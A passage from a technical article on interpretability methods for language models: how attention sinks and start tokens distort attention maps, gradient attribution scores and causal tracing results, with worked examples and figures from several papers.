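|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B v0.1 | 6.94 | 0.16 | 2.38 |
| Llama 2 7B | 7.00 | 0.28 | 1.75 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 11.81 | 6.81 | 58.19 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 11.25 | 2.31 | 1.31 |
| Qwen3 8B | 10.44 | 7.31 | 4.94 |

The results for Mistral and Llama 2 are clear. Both models depend on the start token's contribution, but it hardly matters whether that contribution comes from the actual prompt. Pythia depends on it far more, and replacing it with a constant prevents most of the damage that removing it would cause.

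In the two Qwen models, using the constant does more harm than removal. 大橋 and colleagues suggest that models with explicit bias terms in their attention layers rely less on the sink to act as a bias. That can't fully explain the result, because Qwen3 has no such terms. Almost all the damage in Qwen3 comes from the early layers, and using the constant only in the middle or late layers did no measurable harm. Peng and colleagues note that Qwen models do not put a start token before the text. The first position may therefore hold a different word each time, and its states in the early layers would still reflect that word. If so, the sink becomes a constant only after the MLPs have amplified it.

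Mistral's rise of 2.38 does not necessarily contradict Peng's finding that its loss fell slightly without the start token. The experiments used different versions of Mistral and different texts, and they also removed different things. Peng left out the token itself, which lets the heads redistribute their weight over the remaining tokens. The other experiment removed only the token's contribution, so most of the heads' weight still went to a position that supplied nothing. Predicting the result requires knowing which of the two was removed.

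### Models with another way to do nothing

Developers can give heads an alternative to the first position. The 2023 paper that named attention sinks trained a model with a dedicated sink token at the start of every sample. The model performed about as well as an ordinary one, and its heads concentrated their attention on the new token in all layers. It needed only that token to stay stable on long texts, while the ordinary model needed several opening tokens.

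A more recent design, which OpenAI used in its open-weight GPT-OSS models, adds a learned number *c* to the softmax of each head:

*a*(*i*,*j*) = exp(*s*(*i*,*j*)) / (exp(*c*) + Σ exp(*s*(*i*,*k*)))

The weights on real tokens can now add up to less than 1, and the rest goes to a learned sink that has no position in the text and no value vector. If this sink received the 0.80 weight that the start token has in the worked example, the head would output 0.17. A researcher could not remove the sink by editing the prompt, and a method that scores only input tokens would not report it.

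A learned sink does not always replace the first token as the attention sink. Lai, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *MiniMax Sparse Attention*, tried one in a 10-billion-parameter test model. In some heads it absorbed most of the sink attention, but in others the first token remained the main sink. Perplexity did not consistently improve, so they left the learned sink out of their final design. Researchers therefore cannot assume that the first token behaves like an ordinary token in a model with learned sinks.

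Gated attention seems to go further. It multiplies each head's output by numbers between 0 and 1 that the model computes from the current state, so a head can attend to a word and still add almost nothing. *What Broke & Why* (2026) reports that training with such gates reduced the average attention to the first token from 46.7% to 4.8% in a 15-billion-parameter model, and slightly improved its predictions. Because the gate acts after softmax, it affects the attention weights only indirectly. During training, it removes the need for a sink to keep a head's output small.

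Removing the sink makes attention maps look more meaningful, but the weights in these models still have to be combined with the gate. A gated head could put weights of 0.75 and 0.25 on the subject and the other token, which gives 0.85 as before, and then multiply the result by 0.2. Its output would be 0.17, the same as with a sink whose value is zero. The head would appear from its attention map to copy a lot from the subject, although it copies very little.

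It is also unclear whether removing sinks is an improvement in itself. Peng and colleagues trained models with two methods that help the first-position sink form earlier, and these models performed about as well as gated ones. Gating and earlier sink formation may both work because they give heads a reliable way to do nothing.

Gating may also encourage broadcast sinks. In the image models that Fesser and colleagues trained, it reduced no-op sinks from 0.25 per image to zero but increased broadcast sinks from 0.09 to 3.80. If language models respond the same way, gated versions will have fewer tokens that only absorb attention and more that contribute to other positions, and leaving the contributing tokens out of an analysis would be harder to justify.

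## Gradient attribution on factual questions

Gradient methods score each input token for its effect on the model's final output. They give large scores to tokens without subject matter, as attention weights do, partly because of how the methods compute the scores. The clearest case is Integrated Gradients, a widely used method whose scores depend on a baseline input that represents "no information".

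### The baseline decides which tokens can score

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan introduced the method in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017). Let *x* be the real input, *x*′ the baseline, and *f* the output to explain, such as the model's raw score (its logit) for "Seattle". The attribution to input *i* is:

*A*(*i*) = (*x*(*i*) − *x*′(*i*)) × ∫ ∂*f*(*x*′ + *α*(*x* − *x*′)) / ∂*x*(*i*) d*α*, with *α* running from 0 to 1

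The method follows a straight line from the baseline to the real input, where *α* is the fraction of the line covered. At each point it computes the gradient, which is how fast the output changes with input *i*. It averages these gradients and multiplies the average by the change in input *i* from its baseline value to its real value. In a language model, the inputs are the numbers in the token embeddings, so a token's score combines the scores of all its numbers. Software approximates the integral with a limited number of points, often about 20.

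The scores obey a rule called completeness:

Σ *A*(*i*) = *f*(*x*) − *f*(*x*′)

If the logit for "Seattle" is 0 at the baseline and 12 at the real prompt, the scores add up to 12. This property, called completeness, fixes the total but doesn't guarantee that the method divides the credit correctly. According to *Using the Path of Least Resistance to Explain Deep Networks* (2025), completeness also holds for other paths between the same two inputs, and these can divide the total differently. Completeness also doesn't determine the right baseline.

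"Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks" (2017) suggests a black image as the baseline for images and an all-zero embedding for text. With a zero baseline, every token's embedding differs from the baseline, so the start token can receive a score like any other token. If the baseline keeps the start token's real embedding, that difference is zero, so the token's score is zero no matter how much the model depends on it.

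An invented example shows why this matters for the other tokens as well. Suppose the logit for "Seattle" is:

*f* = 2 × *N* × *S* + 1.5 × *C*

*N*, *S* and *C* stand for "Needle", the start token and "city". Each variable is 0 when its token is blank and 1 when its token is as in the real prompt. The start token has nothing to do with Seattle, but this model can use "Needle" only when the start token is in place.

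| Procedure | Needle | city | Start token | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero baseline for every token | 1.0 | 1.5 | 1.0 | 3.5 |
| The same scores, omitting the start token | 1.0 | 1.5 | not reported | 2.5 |
| Holding the start token fixed | 2.0 | 1.5 | 0 | 3.5 |

When every token has a zero baseline, "Needle" and the start token split the credit for their joint effect, so "city" scores highest. It still does if the start token's score is omitted. Holding the start token fixed gives all the joint credit to "Needle", which then scores highest. Both complete sets of scores add up to 3.5, so completeness can't be used to decide which word matters more. The choice of procedure depends on the research question, and a researcher who wants to know what the subject contributes in a normally formatted prompt should hold the start token fixed.

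### Where the scores went on 120 questions

The 36% share for chat-format tokens mentioned earlier comes from *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models*, by Giang Nguyen of Guide Labs. Nguyen prompted OLMoE-1B-7B with 120 questions from Natural Questions. The model generated answers of up to 16 tokens, always choosing the most likely next token. Nguyen then applied Integrated Gradients with a zero baseline to the logit of each generated token.

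| Part of the input | Share of absolute attribution | Share after omitting the template |
|---|---|---|
| Chat-template tokens | 36% | not reported |
| Words already generated | 29% | 45% |
| Question | 25% | 39% |
| System prompt | 10% | 16% |

The right-hand column shows the published averages divided by 0.64. Rescaling each prompt before averaging could give slightly different numbers. Nguyen attributes much of the template's share to the start token's role as an attention sink.

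Absolute attribution ignores signs. If one token raises the logit by 5 and another lowers it by 5, together they add 0 to the completeness total but 10 to the absolute total. Some of the template's tokens may have lowered the answers' logits, so the template did not necessarily supply 36% of the evidence for them.

Completeness is also unreliable in this model. OLMoE sends each token through a few of many small "expert" networks, and its choice of experts can switch suddenly along the path. A switch changes the output but does not appear in any gradient. On 60 of the questions, the median gap between the two sides of the completeness equation was 56% of the output change with 20 points on the path, 121% with 50 and 47% with 200. When Nguyen kept the experts that the model had chosen for the real input, the gap at 200 points fell to 17%. The shares in the table are therefore best treated as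 a rough ranking.

Omitting the template tokens and rescaling divides every remaining score in a prompt by the same number, so it preserves that ranking within the prompt but can change comparisons between prompts. Suppose "Needle" has 20% of the attribution in a prompt where the template has 20%, and "Canada" has 15% in another where the template has 60%. After rescaling, "Needle" has 25% and "Canada" has about 38%. A researcher who pools rescaled scores from many prompts may mistake a difference in template attribution for a difference between subjects.

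Holding some tokens fixed can change how the others rank, even within a single prompt, as Nguyen showed with the generated words. When a model translates "The dog is black" as "Le chien est noir", the words "Le chien est" help it predict "noir", so they should score high if the question is what predicted the next token. But if the question is which English word led to "noir", the answer should be "black". Nguyen uses the term "self-attribution fallacy" for treating the first set of scores as an answer to the second question.

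Holding the generated words fixed gave the correlation of 0.63 mentioned earlier, but the seemingly trivial choice of which output value to explain had about as much effect. Explaining the answer token's probability instead of its logit gave a correlation of 0.62 with the original ranking, and using its log probability gave 0.57. None of Nguyen's runs held only the template tokens fixed, so it is unclear how much the start token distorts the ranking of the question's words.

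Nguyen also tested whether the rankings identified tokens that affect the output. Removing tokens in order of their scores damaged the output more than removing them in random order for 91% of the generated tokens. In a similar test that added tokens back, the ranking did better than random order for 78%. This is good evidence that the rankings are not noise. But it doesn't show that the method found the words the answer depends on, because a ranking with the start token near the top could pass only because removing that token disrupts the model.

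### The path begins with a nearly blank prompt

Part of the start token's Integrated Gradients score may come from the method's path rather than the real prompt. In *Jacobian Scopes*, Liu, Zadeoğlu and colleagues (2026) examined the gradients at separate points along this path. In one of their examples, Llama 3.2 1B predicts that a person is "liberal", and the gradient at the real prompt is largest for the word "Columbia". Integrated Gradients gave such high scores to tokens near the beginning of the text that "Columbia" no longer stood out.

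When *α* is about 0.01, every embedding is scaled to 1% of its real size. The gradients there were largest at the earliest positions and fell roughly exponentially along the text. At larger values of *α*, function words such as "and" often had the largest gradients. "Columbia" stood out only when *α* was close to 1, near the real prompt.

The gradients near the blank baseline were also very large, so they dominated the average. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the gradient is measured at 20 points along the path. At 18 of them, it is 1 for the first token and 4 for "Columbia". At the two points nearest the baseline, it is 60 for the first token and 2 for "Columbia". The first token then averages 6.9 and "Columbia" 3.8, although "Columbia" had the larger gradient at 18 of the 20 points.

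Normalisation probably explains some of this. Before the first attention step, the model divides each embedding by a measure of its size. An embedding scaled down to a tenth of its real size comes out almost the same as the full one, so the same small change to it has about ten times the effect. When the embedding is very close to zero, a small constant in the denominator limits this growth.

Liu and colleagues attribute the concentration on early positions to attention sinks, but the causal mask could have a similar effect without any sink. At a baseline of zeros, all positions hold the same vector, and Llama 3 8B spread its attention evenly when Gu and colleagues gave it one repeated token. If each of three positions spreads its attention evenly over itself and any earlier positions in each of two layers, then, ignoring the residual connection, the last position gets 61% of its final state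 from the first position, 28% from the second and 11% from itself. The first position contributes most because it feeds into every later position. Both sinks and the mask may contribute to the concentration, and the plots do not separate their effects.

If the mask contributes, excluding the start token will not fully solve the problem. A subject at the beginning of a prompt, like "The Space Needle", would also receive more attribution because of its early position. Nguyen's zero baseline has the same weakness, so some of the template's 36% may reflect how OLMoE handles nearly blank prompts.

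A baseline used in the model's training might help. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) object in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* that the model never learned to handle zero vectors or random tokens, so its response to them may not reveal what a token does in normal use. Their own model, Steerling-8B, was trained to fill in masked tokens, and they use the mask to represent a missing word. Most models that predict the next word have no mask token. Even in a model that has one, the points between the mask and the real word are unfamiliar, because no training text contains an embedding that is half mask and half "Needle". BERT has a mask token but was never trained with it in place of CLS or SEP, so the mask would also be a poor baseline for those two tokens.

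### Scores without a path

Liu and colleagues avoid the blank prompt by using only the gradient at the real input. Their score for token *t* is:

score(*t*) = length of *v* · *J*(*t*)

*J*(*t*) is a matrix that describes how the model's final state responds to small changes in the token's embedding, and *v* is the direction in the final state that the researcher wants to explain. The score is the largest change along *v* that a tiny nudge of a given size could cause. There are three versions:

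- Semantic Scope uses the direction that raises the logit of one chosen token, such as "Seattle". The score is then simply the length of that logit's gradient.
- Fisher Scope uses the direction that most changes the probabilities of all possible next tokens taken together.
- Temperature Scope uses the direction of the final state itself, which controls how confident the prediction is.

Each of these methods needs one backward pass through the model, so Integrated Gradients with 20 points takes about 20 times as much computation. They use no baseline, so a researcher can't choose one that sets the start token's score to zero. The scores also have no completeness rule, and they bring back the saturation problem that Integrated Gradients was meant to address. These methods don't get rid of sinks either. When Llama continued a random sequence of numbers, Temperature Scope gave the earliest tokens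 raised scores, which Liu and colleagues again attributed to the attention sink.

They compared the methods by replacing the highest-scoring 5%, 10% and 20% of tokens with zeros and measuring the fall in the log-probability of the correct next token. A larger fall means the method found tokens the model relied on more. The table also includes gradient × input, which multiplies each embedding by its gradient at the real prompt. Integrated Gradients with a zero baseline would give the same result if it used only the last point of the path, so comparing the two isolates the effect of the path.

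| Model and task | Integrated Gradients | Gradient × input | Semantic Scope | Fisher Scope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B, last word of a story passage | 0.69 | 1.12 | 1.16 | 1.17 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, translation | 0.61 | 0.77 | 0.78 | 0.80 |
| Qwen2.5 3B, last word of a story passage | 1.39 | 1.39 | 1.34 | 1.41 |
| Qwen2.5 3B, translation | 1.12 | 1.11 | 1.01 | 1.15 |
| Gemma 3 4B, last word of a story passage | 1.50 | 1.70 | 1.78 | 1.81 |
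| Gemma 3 4B, translation | 1.34 | 1.17 | 1.06 | 1.20 |

The path clearly hurts in Llama and makes almost no difference in Qwen. In Gemma, it hurts on one task and helps on the other. It does the most damage in a smaller Gemma model, with 0.69 against 1.56 on the story passages. The model families differ in many ways, so it is unclear whether these differences are related to the start token, which Qwen models do not normally use.

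Integrated Gradients clearly outperformed Fisher Scope only on Gemma's translations, and that advantage disappeared when Liu and colleagues replaced tokens with padding instead of zeros. Integrated Gradients then scored 0.42 and Fisher Scope 0.46. The choice of what represents a missing token therefore affects the test of an attribution method as well as the method itself. Liu and colleagues deliberately avoided start and end tokens as replacements because these can act as attention sinks and would have added a new sink wherever they replaced a word.

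### A skip list for Llama

Another approach is to decide in advance which tokens should not count. In *Aligning What LLMs Do and Say*, Admoni and colleagues had Llama models answer multiple-choice questions and then explain their answers. They scored the prompt tokens once for the answer and once for the explanation, to see whether both relied on the same words. They used two scoring methods, a version of Integrated Gradients and LIME, which replaces random sets of tokens with padding and fits a simple model to the results.

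Their skip list for Llama contains the start token, the markers that open and close a role header, the end-of-turn marker, a newline token and an arrow symbol. The method holds these tokens fixed at their real values while it changes the others, and omits them when it compares the two sets of scores. The words "user" and "assistant" are not on the list, though they are also part of the chat template.

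The paper is inconsistent about punctuation. The main text gives it as an example of a skipped token, but according to the appendix that lists the skipped tokens, the main experiments kept punctuation and common function words because their scores may reflect reasoning the model has learned. The appendix is more specific and is probably right about what the researchers did. Its reason for keeping punctuation is good, but it would apply equally to newlines, which they skipped. Newlines separate the answer options in their prompts, so a newline could carry information about the preceding option, just as a full stop could about a sentence.

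A list like this could have a large effect on the results. Admoni and colleagues measure agreement with a rank correlation. If four content words rank 1, 2, 3, 4 for the answer and 2, 4, 1, 3 for the explanation, the correlation is 0. Adding four markers that outrank all the words in both rankings, in the same order, raises the correlation to 0.88, although the model used the content words no more consistently than before.

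This is a strong reason to exclude the markers, but the paper reports no comparison with and without the list. Its software has a setting for excluding punctuation and function words in such tests. A comparison would have been useful because the researchers also used these correlations to choose training examples when they fine-tuned the models to prefer explanations whose scores agreed with those for the answer. An unsuitable list would therefore affect the trained models as well as the measurements.

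### An invented reason for a full stop

Leaving punctuation in creates a different risk, that someone will read meaning into its score. *Simplifying Outcomes of Language Model Component Analyses with ELIA* (Eidt and Feldhus, 2026) describes a web application that explains attribution heatmaps to people without specialist training. The application analyses OLMo 2, a 7-billion-parameter model, and offers three methods, including Integrated Gradients. A second model, Qwen2.5-VL-72B, takes the heatmap as input and generates an explanation in plain English.

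One of their examples concerns the capital of France. Of the tokens discussed, the full stop at the end of the prompt has the highest peak score, 0.32, for its effect on "It", the first word of the next sentence. It also has the highest average score, 0.17, compared with 0.16 for "The" and 0.15 for "of". According to the generated explanation, the full stop showed that the model "recognized the need to start a new sentence", while "The" set a formal tone and "of" helped the model connect "capital" with "France" and arrive at "Paris".

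The heatmap supports none of these reasons. The remark about the full stop is at least plausible, since a new sentence usually follows one. But the model predicts "It" from the last position in the prompt, so any token there, including a full stop, might score highly. The capital letter in "The" suggests that it opened the prompt, so its high score may come from its position rather than its tone.

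ELIA's checking system marked these claims "Verified". For most of them, the evidence it lists is that the named tokens scored above a threshold. For instance, it confirmed that "The" had a high average, but this does not show that "The" set the tone. For claims that are not about numbers, the system prompts Qwen again, this time to judge whether the claim is plausible. Across all the explanations of Integrated Gradients heatmaps that Eidt and Feldhus tested, the system verified 56 of 61 claims, or 92%. That figure mainly measures whether the explanations describe the heatmap correctly, not whether they give the right causes.

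In another example, the prompt is "The capital of France is", with no full stop, and the saliency method gives "France" the highest score, as most people would expect. This doesn't show that the full stop caused the trouble in the other case, because the prompts differ and the methods may too. But a high score on a full stop lacks the obvious explanation that a high score on a content word has, so a fluent writer, human or machine, can give almost any explanation for it.

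### Scoring sentences instead of tokens

A researcher can also avoid the problem by not scoring the markers. Context attribution does this for questions about a supplied document. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry, 2025) describes it as finding which parts of the document a model used in its response. It can score the document's sentences, words or tokens, while the question and the chat template stay in the prompt unscored.

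To measure a sentence's effect, the method blocks attention to all its tokens in every layer and head. In each trial, it blocks each sentence with probability one half and records the probability of the original response. It then fits a linear model to the results, which gives each sentence a score. This handles duplicate evidence better than removing one sentence at a time. If two sentences both state the answer, the response loses its support only when both are blocked, and the linear fit gives each sentence half the credit.

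Blocking sentences but not the start token also disrupts attention less. In the earlier example, blocking the start token raised the weight on "Needle" fivefold. Blocking "Needle" instead raises the start token's weight only from 0.80 to 0.94 and the rest from 0.05 to 0.06. The start token takes most of the freed weight, so the other words keep roughly their normal influence.

A sentence's full stop is part of the sentence, so its effect counts towards the sentence's score. If the model has gathered information about the sentence at the full stop, blocking the sentence blocks that information too. The researcher therefore does not have to decide whether the full stop is noise.

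Since fitting a new linear model for every response is slow, Cohen-Wang and colleagues also trained a faster method that uses attention weights to predict the effects of blocking. It learns how much weight to give each attention head from 2,000 examples, each with 32 random blockings. In one example, the model correctly answered that the shortest field goal in an American football report was 21 yards. The trained method gave high scores to tokens related to that answer, while a plain average over all heads gave its highest score to a seemingly arbitrary token. Restricting the scores to the document keeps template tokens out of the results, but a poor method remains unreliable when it scores single tokens.

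Context attribution reveals little about factual recall. The prompt "The Space Needle is in the city of" is a single unfinished sentence with no accompanying document. Scoring it as one unit would show only that the model's answer depends on the prompt. A researcher could instead score "The Space Needle" and "is in the city of" as separate units and leave any start token or template unscored. That would measure how much the answer depends on the subject, but not which layers retrieve "Seattle".

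## Causal tracing of facts in GPT-2 XL

Meng, Bau and colleagues developed causal tracing in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022) to find which layers retrieve a fact. They applied it mainly to GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers and 1.5 billion parameters. Their results for that model are now of historical interest, but researchers still use the method. It gives a start token before the subject a score of exactly zero, which is easy to misread.

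### Three runs

One of the prompts is "The Space Needle is in downtown", which the model should complete with "Seattle". Tracing it takes three runs:

1. In the clean run, the model receives the normal prompt, and the researcher saves the state at every position and layer.
2. In the corrupted run, the researcher adds random noise to the embeddings of the subject's tokens, and the probability of "Seattle" falls.
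3. In the restored run, the noise stays in place, but the researcher overwrites one state with its saved clean value and lets the model continue from there.

The noise has a mean of zero and a standard deviation three times that of the model's token embeddings. Meng and colleagues used ten noise samples for each prompt. They compared the runs with two quantities:

total effect = P(Seattle | clean run) − P(Seattle | corrupted run)

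indirect effect of a state = P(Seattle | restored run) − P(Seattle | corrupted run)

The total effect is the probability that the noise destroys, and the indirect effect is the part that one clean state recovers.

The experiment covered 1,000 facts that GPT-2 XL completed correctly, meaning that the model's own continuation named the correct object before any other capitalised word. On average, the noise lowered the probability of the correct answer from 27.0% to about 8.5%, a total effect of roughly 18.6 percentage points.

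A position's state includes everything the model has computed there so far, so restoring it does not show whether the effect came from attention or an MLP. To separate them, Meng and colleagues restored only the MLP outputs or only the attention outputs. Restoring a single layer's output had almost no effect, so they restored ten layers at once, from four below the chosen layer to five above it.

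Prompts differ in length, so the averages group tokens by their role in the prompt, such as the last token of the subject, rather than by position number. *Relation Also Knows* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) lists seven such groups for its own traces of GPT-2 XL: any words before the subject; the first, middle and last tokens of the subject; and the first, middle and last tokens of the words after it. A start token has no group of its own.

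| What Meng and colleagues restored | Position | Average indirect effect, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| One state, after layer 15 | Last subject token | 8.7 |
| Ten MLP outputs, around layer 17 | Last subject token | 6.6 |
| Ten attention outputs | Last subject token | 1.6 |
| Ten attention outputs, around layer 32 | Last prompt token | about 8.0 |

(The last figure comes from subtracting the corrupted average from the restored one. The paper's appendix gives a restored average for the single state that implies an effect of only 6.5 points. It gives the same average for the MLP window, so one of the two may be a copying error.)

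Restoring a single clean state in the middle layers, at the last token of the subject's name, recovered nearly half of the lost probability. Meng and colleagues concluded that the middle-layer MLPs retrieve facts about the subject at that token, and that attention in later layers copies the result to the end of the prompt.

"Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT" tested the MLPs' role by restoring a hidden state while keeping the MLP outputs at that position at their corrupted values. Restoring a state in the lowest layers then no longer helped the model recover the correct answer, while restoring one in higher layers still did. Freezing the attention outputs instead didn't produce this pattern. These results are what we would expect if the MLPs in between turn the subject's name into facts about it.

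The division between an early MLP site and a late attention site is less clear than it appears in the averages. Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *What Does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to Do with Knowledge?*, repeated the tracing on grammatical choices, such as whether a noun should be singular or plural, and could not distinguish the two sites. They report that many traces of facts do not show the distinction either.

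### Why the start token scores exactly zero

Suppose the prompt begins with a start token at position 1 and the subject comes later. Let *h*(1,*l*) be the start token's state after layer *l*.

Before the first layer, *h*(1,0) is the start token's embedding, plus a position vector in models that use one. The researcher adds noise only to the subject, so *h*(1,0) is the same in the clean and corrupted runs.

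Suppose *h*(1,*l*−1) is the same in both runs. The causal mask lets position 1 attend only to itself, so its attention output at layer *l* depends only on *h*(1,*l*−1). The MLP processes each position separately, so its output at position 1 also depends only on *h*(1,*l*−1). Both runs add the same outputs to the same state, so *h*(1,*l*) is also the same.

This argument applies to each layer in turn, so the start token's state is identical in the two runs all the way up. Restoring it overwrites a state with a copy of itself:

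indirect effect = P(Seattle | corrupted run) − P(Seattle | corrupted run) = 0

The result does not depend on the noise, the layer, the window size or the measure of the output. It also holds for every other position before the first noised token, which in a chat prompt includes any system prompt and the markers that introduce the user's turn.

Attribution patching gives the same zero. As Nanda, in *Attribution Patching*, describes it, the method approximates many patches at once by treating the model as linear near the corrupted run:

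score of a state = gradient in the corrupted run · (clean state − corrupted state)

The difference in brackets is zero for the start token, so the score is zero however large the gradient is. This is not an approximation error, because exact patching also gives zero. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, found that attribution patching can miss important components because its gradients are misleading, and they proposed corrections. Corrections of that kind would not change the start token's score.

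Copying the start token's state between the clean and corrupted runs changes nothing in either direction, because the state is the same in both. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) distinguishes denoising, which copies clean states into a corrupted run, from noising, which copies corrupted states into a clean run. Denoising tests whether a state is enough to restore the answer, and noising tests whether the answer depends on it. The two tests often give different results. For example, if an answer requires two components together, repairing only one may have no effect, while damaging either one is enough to lose the answer.

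The table below uses invented probabilities of 0.60 in the clean run and 0.10 in the corrupted run. The results for "Needle" and for zeroing are also invented, but the zeros follow from the proof.

| Intervention | P(Seattle) before | P(Seattle) after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restore the clean state at "Needle" in the corrupted run | 0.10 | 0.40 | +0.30 |
| Restore the start token's clean state in the corrupted run | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0 |
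| Copy the start token's corrupted state into the clean run | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0 |
| Replace the start token's state with its average over many prompts | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0 |
| Set the start token's state to zero in the clean run | 0.60 | 0.05 | −0.55 |

Replacing a state with its average, known as mean ablation, has no effect here because the start token has the same state in every prompt, so the average is the state itself. (This assumes that the researcher averages over the first position only and that every prompt begins with the same token.)

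Setting the state to zero is different because the model never encounters a zero state in normal use. If the start token was an attention sink, zeroing could inflate the other tokens' contributions, much as blocking the start token does, and the model could fail to give the answer even if no information about the Space Needle was lost.

In *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, Li and Janson (2024) distinguish two ways that replacing a state can harm a model. "Deletion" removes information about the prompt, while "spoofing" inserts information that is misleading or conflicts with the rest. The start token's state contains no information about the prompt, so all the damage from zeroing it is spoofing. Li and Janson's method replaces a component's value with the constant that does the least harm. For the start token, that constant is its normal state, which does no harm.

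Spoofing seems common in other components too. Li and Janson tested GPT-2 small on a task of predicting a person's name and found that, for the median attention head or MLP, the loss with the best constant was 11.1% of the loss with zeros.

### What the zero leaves out

Causal tracing and zeroing can give different results for the start token without contradicting each other, because they measure different things. Heimersheim and Nanda stress that patching finds only what differs between the two prompts. In their example, the prompts are "Angela Merkel is the leader of" and "Joe Biden is the leader of". Patching between these can find components that distinguish Merkel from Biden, but not components that detect a political leader or prepare the model to name a country, because those do the same thing in both runs. The start token is an extreme case, since it does the same thing in every run.

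Attention to the start token can also change when the trace assigns its state an effect of zero. Suppose that in the clean run, a head at the last position puts weights of 0.80 on the start token, 0.15 on "Needle" and 0.05 on the rest. In the corrupted run, the noised key at "Needle" no longer matches the head's query, and the weights become 0.94, 0.01 and 0.05. This extra attention to the start token may be part of why the model no longer predicts "Seattle". But the start token's key and value have not changed. The shift comes from the noise at "Needle", so the trace attributes the effect to the clean state there, or to the head's clean output at the last position.

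### Where the proof fails

The proof assumes that the researcher leaves the start token clean, that the subject comes after it, and that the model uses a causal mask. If any of these conditions fails, the score can take any value.

The subject can include the first token, as "The" does in the plain prompt "The Space Needle is in downtown", and the noise then changes that token's state. As the start-token section described, the sink in the smallest GPT-2 comes almost entirely from the first position's learned vector. Meng and colleagues added their noise to the sum of the token's embedding and its position vector, so if GPT-2 XL forms its sink the same way, the noise could weaken the sink as well as hide the subject. Restoring the state at "The" might then raise the probability of "Seattle" by repairing the sink, without supplying any information about the Space Needle.

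This possibility makes some of the paper's exceptions harder to interpret. The decisive token was the first word of the name rather than the last in "Windows Media Player", "Mitsubishi Electric" and "Madame de Montesson". These first words probably carry the most information about the answer, and in the Windows case the information also seemed to pass through attention at "Media". But when a prompt opens with the name, the trace alone cannot distinguish the effect of restoring the word's information from the effect of repairing a sink. Putting a clean start token before the prompt would help, since the sink would then stay the same in both runs.

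The researcher may also corrupt the start token itself, either by adding noise to the whole prompt or by replacing every embedding with a blank one in the corrupted run. The start token's states then differ between the runs, and restoring one may recover a lot of probability. That gain would reflect the damage to the start token, so it would be a poor guide to where the model stores the fact.

The last exception arises when attention runs in both directions. In *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models*, Park and Jo (2026) traced facts in diffusion models, which generate text by filling in mask tokens and have no causal mask. They added noise only to the subject, as in the original method, appended a block of eight mask tokens where the answer would go, and measured the probability of the answer at the first mask token.

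In such a model, a start token has the same embedding in both runs, but from the first attention layer onwards it can attend to the noised subject. Its later states can therefore differ between the runs, and restoring one of them can have an effect. Park and Jo used eight masks instead of one because the number of masks can alter the states at the subject, even though the masks come after it.

Despite this, Park and Jo found an early site at the last subject token, mainly in the MLPs, and a late site at the answer position, mainly in attention. The early site was weaker than in comparable models with a causal mask. Among the third of facts that each model was most confident about, the best layer recovered 31.0% of the lost probability in the diffusion model LLaDA and 85.9% in Llama 3 8B. When they compared facts with similar clean probabilities, LLaDA's peak was still 18% to 57% as high as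 Llama's.

They conclude that recall in diffusion models is more spread out. That fits the data, but the missing causal mask may also contribute. In LLaDA, the noise can reach every position, including those before the subject, so restoring one state leaves more damaged states in place. In Llama, the causal mask keeps the positions before the subject clean.

### The position where the answer comes out

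A start token before the subject always scores zero. The last position of the prompt always scores highly in the late layers, whichever token is there.

The model computes its prediction from the final-layer state at the last position, so restoring that state gives the clean answer, and its indirect effect equals the total effect. With the invented probabilities above, both effects would be 0.60 − 0.10 = 0.50. Restoring the final-layer state at any other position has no effect on the prediction, because no later layer can copy information from it to the last position. Meng and colleagues therefore call the late site unsurprising.

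The last token is "downtown" in "The Space Needle is in downtown", a colon in "Question: Where is the Space Needle? Answer:", and the line break after the assistant header in the chat form from the introduction. The high score therefore falls on a content word, a delimiter or a chat-template token depending on the prompt's format, though the model may retrieve the fact in the same way each time. A high score for the colon shows only that the prompt ends there, not that the colon provides any information about Seattle.

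The late site is still informative below the final layer because the layer where the effect rises shows when the answer reaches the last position. In GPT-2 XL, restoring attention outputs around layer 32 recovered about 8 of the 18.6 lost points, which suggests that those heads move information from the subject to the end of the prompt.

A rule that excludes punctuation or template tokens would therefore remove the place where the answer comes out. How it would do so depends on the type of exclusion:

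- Omitting the colon from the results leaves the model's run intact but hides the late site.
- Deleting it moves the late site to the token before it, and the model may no longer answer in the same way.
- Blocking other positions from attending to it does nothing for the next token, since there are no later positions to block.
- Holding all its internal states at their clean values makes every run give the clean answer, so the total effect and all indirect effects become zero.

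It is harmless to hold fixed only the input embedding of the prompt's last token, as causal tracing does anyway. Skipping all punctuation can also miss the early site. In the prompt "Apple Inc. is based in", the subject ends with a full stop, so skipping punctuation would leave out the last subject token, where the original study found its largest early effect.

### How the corruption affects the result

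The zero at the start token is the same for every way of corrupting the subject. The rest of the map is not.

Meng and colleagues tried several kinds of noise. When the noise had the same standard deviation as the embeddings, instead of the original three times that, the total effect was too small to trace. Noise that matched the average and correlations of real embeddings worked, as did noise drawn uniformly from a fixed range, though both produced smaller effects than the original rule. Also adding noise to the token after the subject made the effects somewhat smaller but left the peak at the last subject token, which shows that the peak does not depend on that token being the last one noised.

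A larger problem is that noised embeddings are unlike anything in the model's training. In *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, Fred Zhang and Neel Nanda replaced the subject with another real subject of the same length, changing "The Eiffel Tower is in" to "The Colosseum is in", for example. They tested GPT-2 XL on 145 pairs of prompts. Noise produced a clear peak in the MLPs around layer 16, but with replacement the peak hardly stood out. Across window sizes, the peak was two to five times higher with noise.

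Zhang and Nanda do not claim that the peak is an illusion, and in an arithmetic task replacement gave a sharper peak than noise did. But they found signs that noise disrupts the model as well as removing information. In GPT-2 small, certain heads copy the right name into the answer. In normal sentences, these heads put an average attention weight of 0.58 on that name. With noise, they split their attention between two names, at 0.26 and 0.21. With replacement, they kept their usual pattern but attended to the other name.

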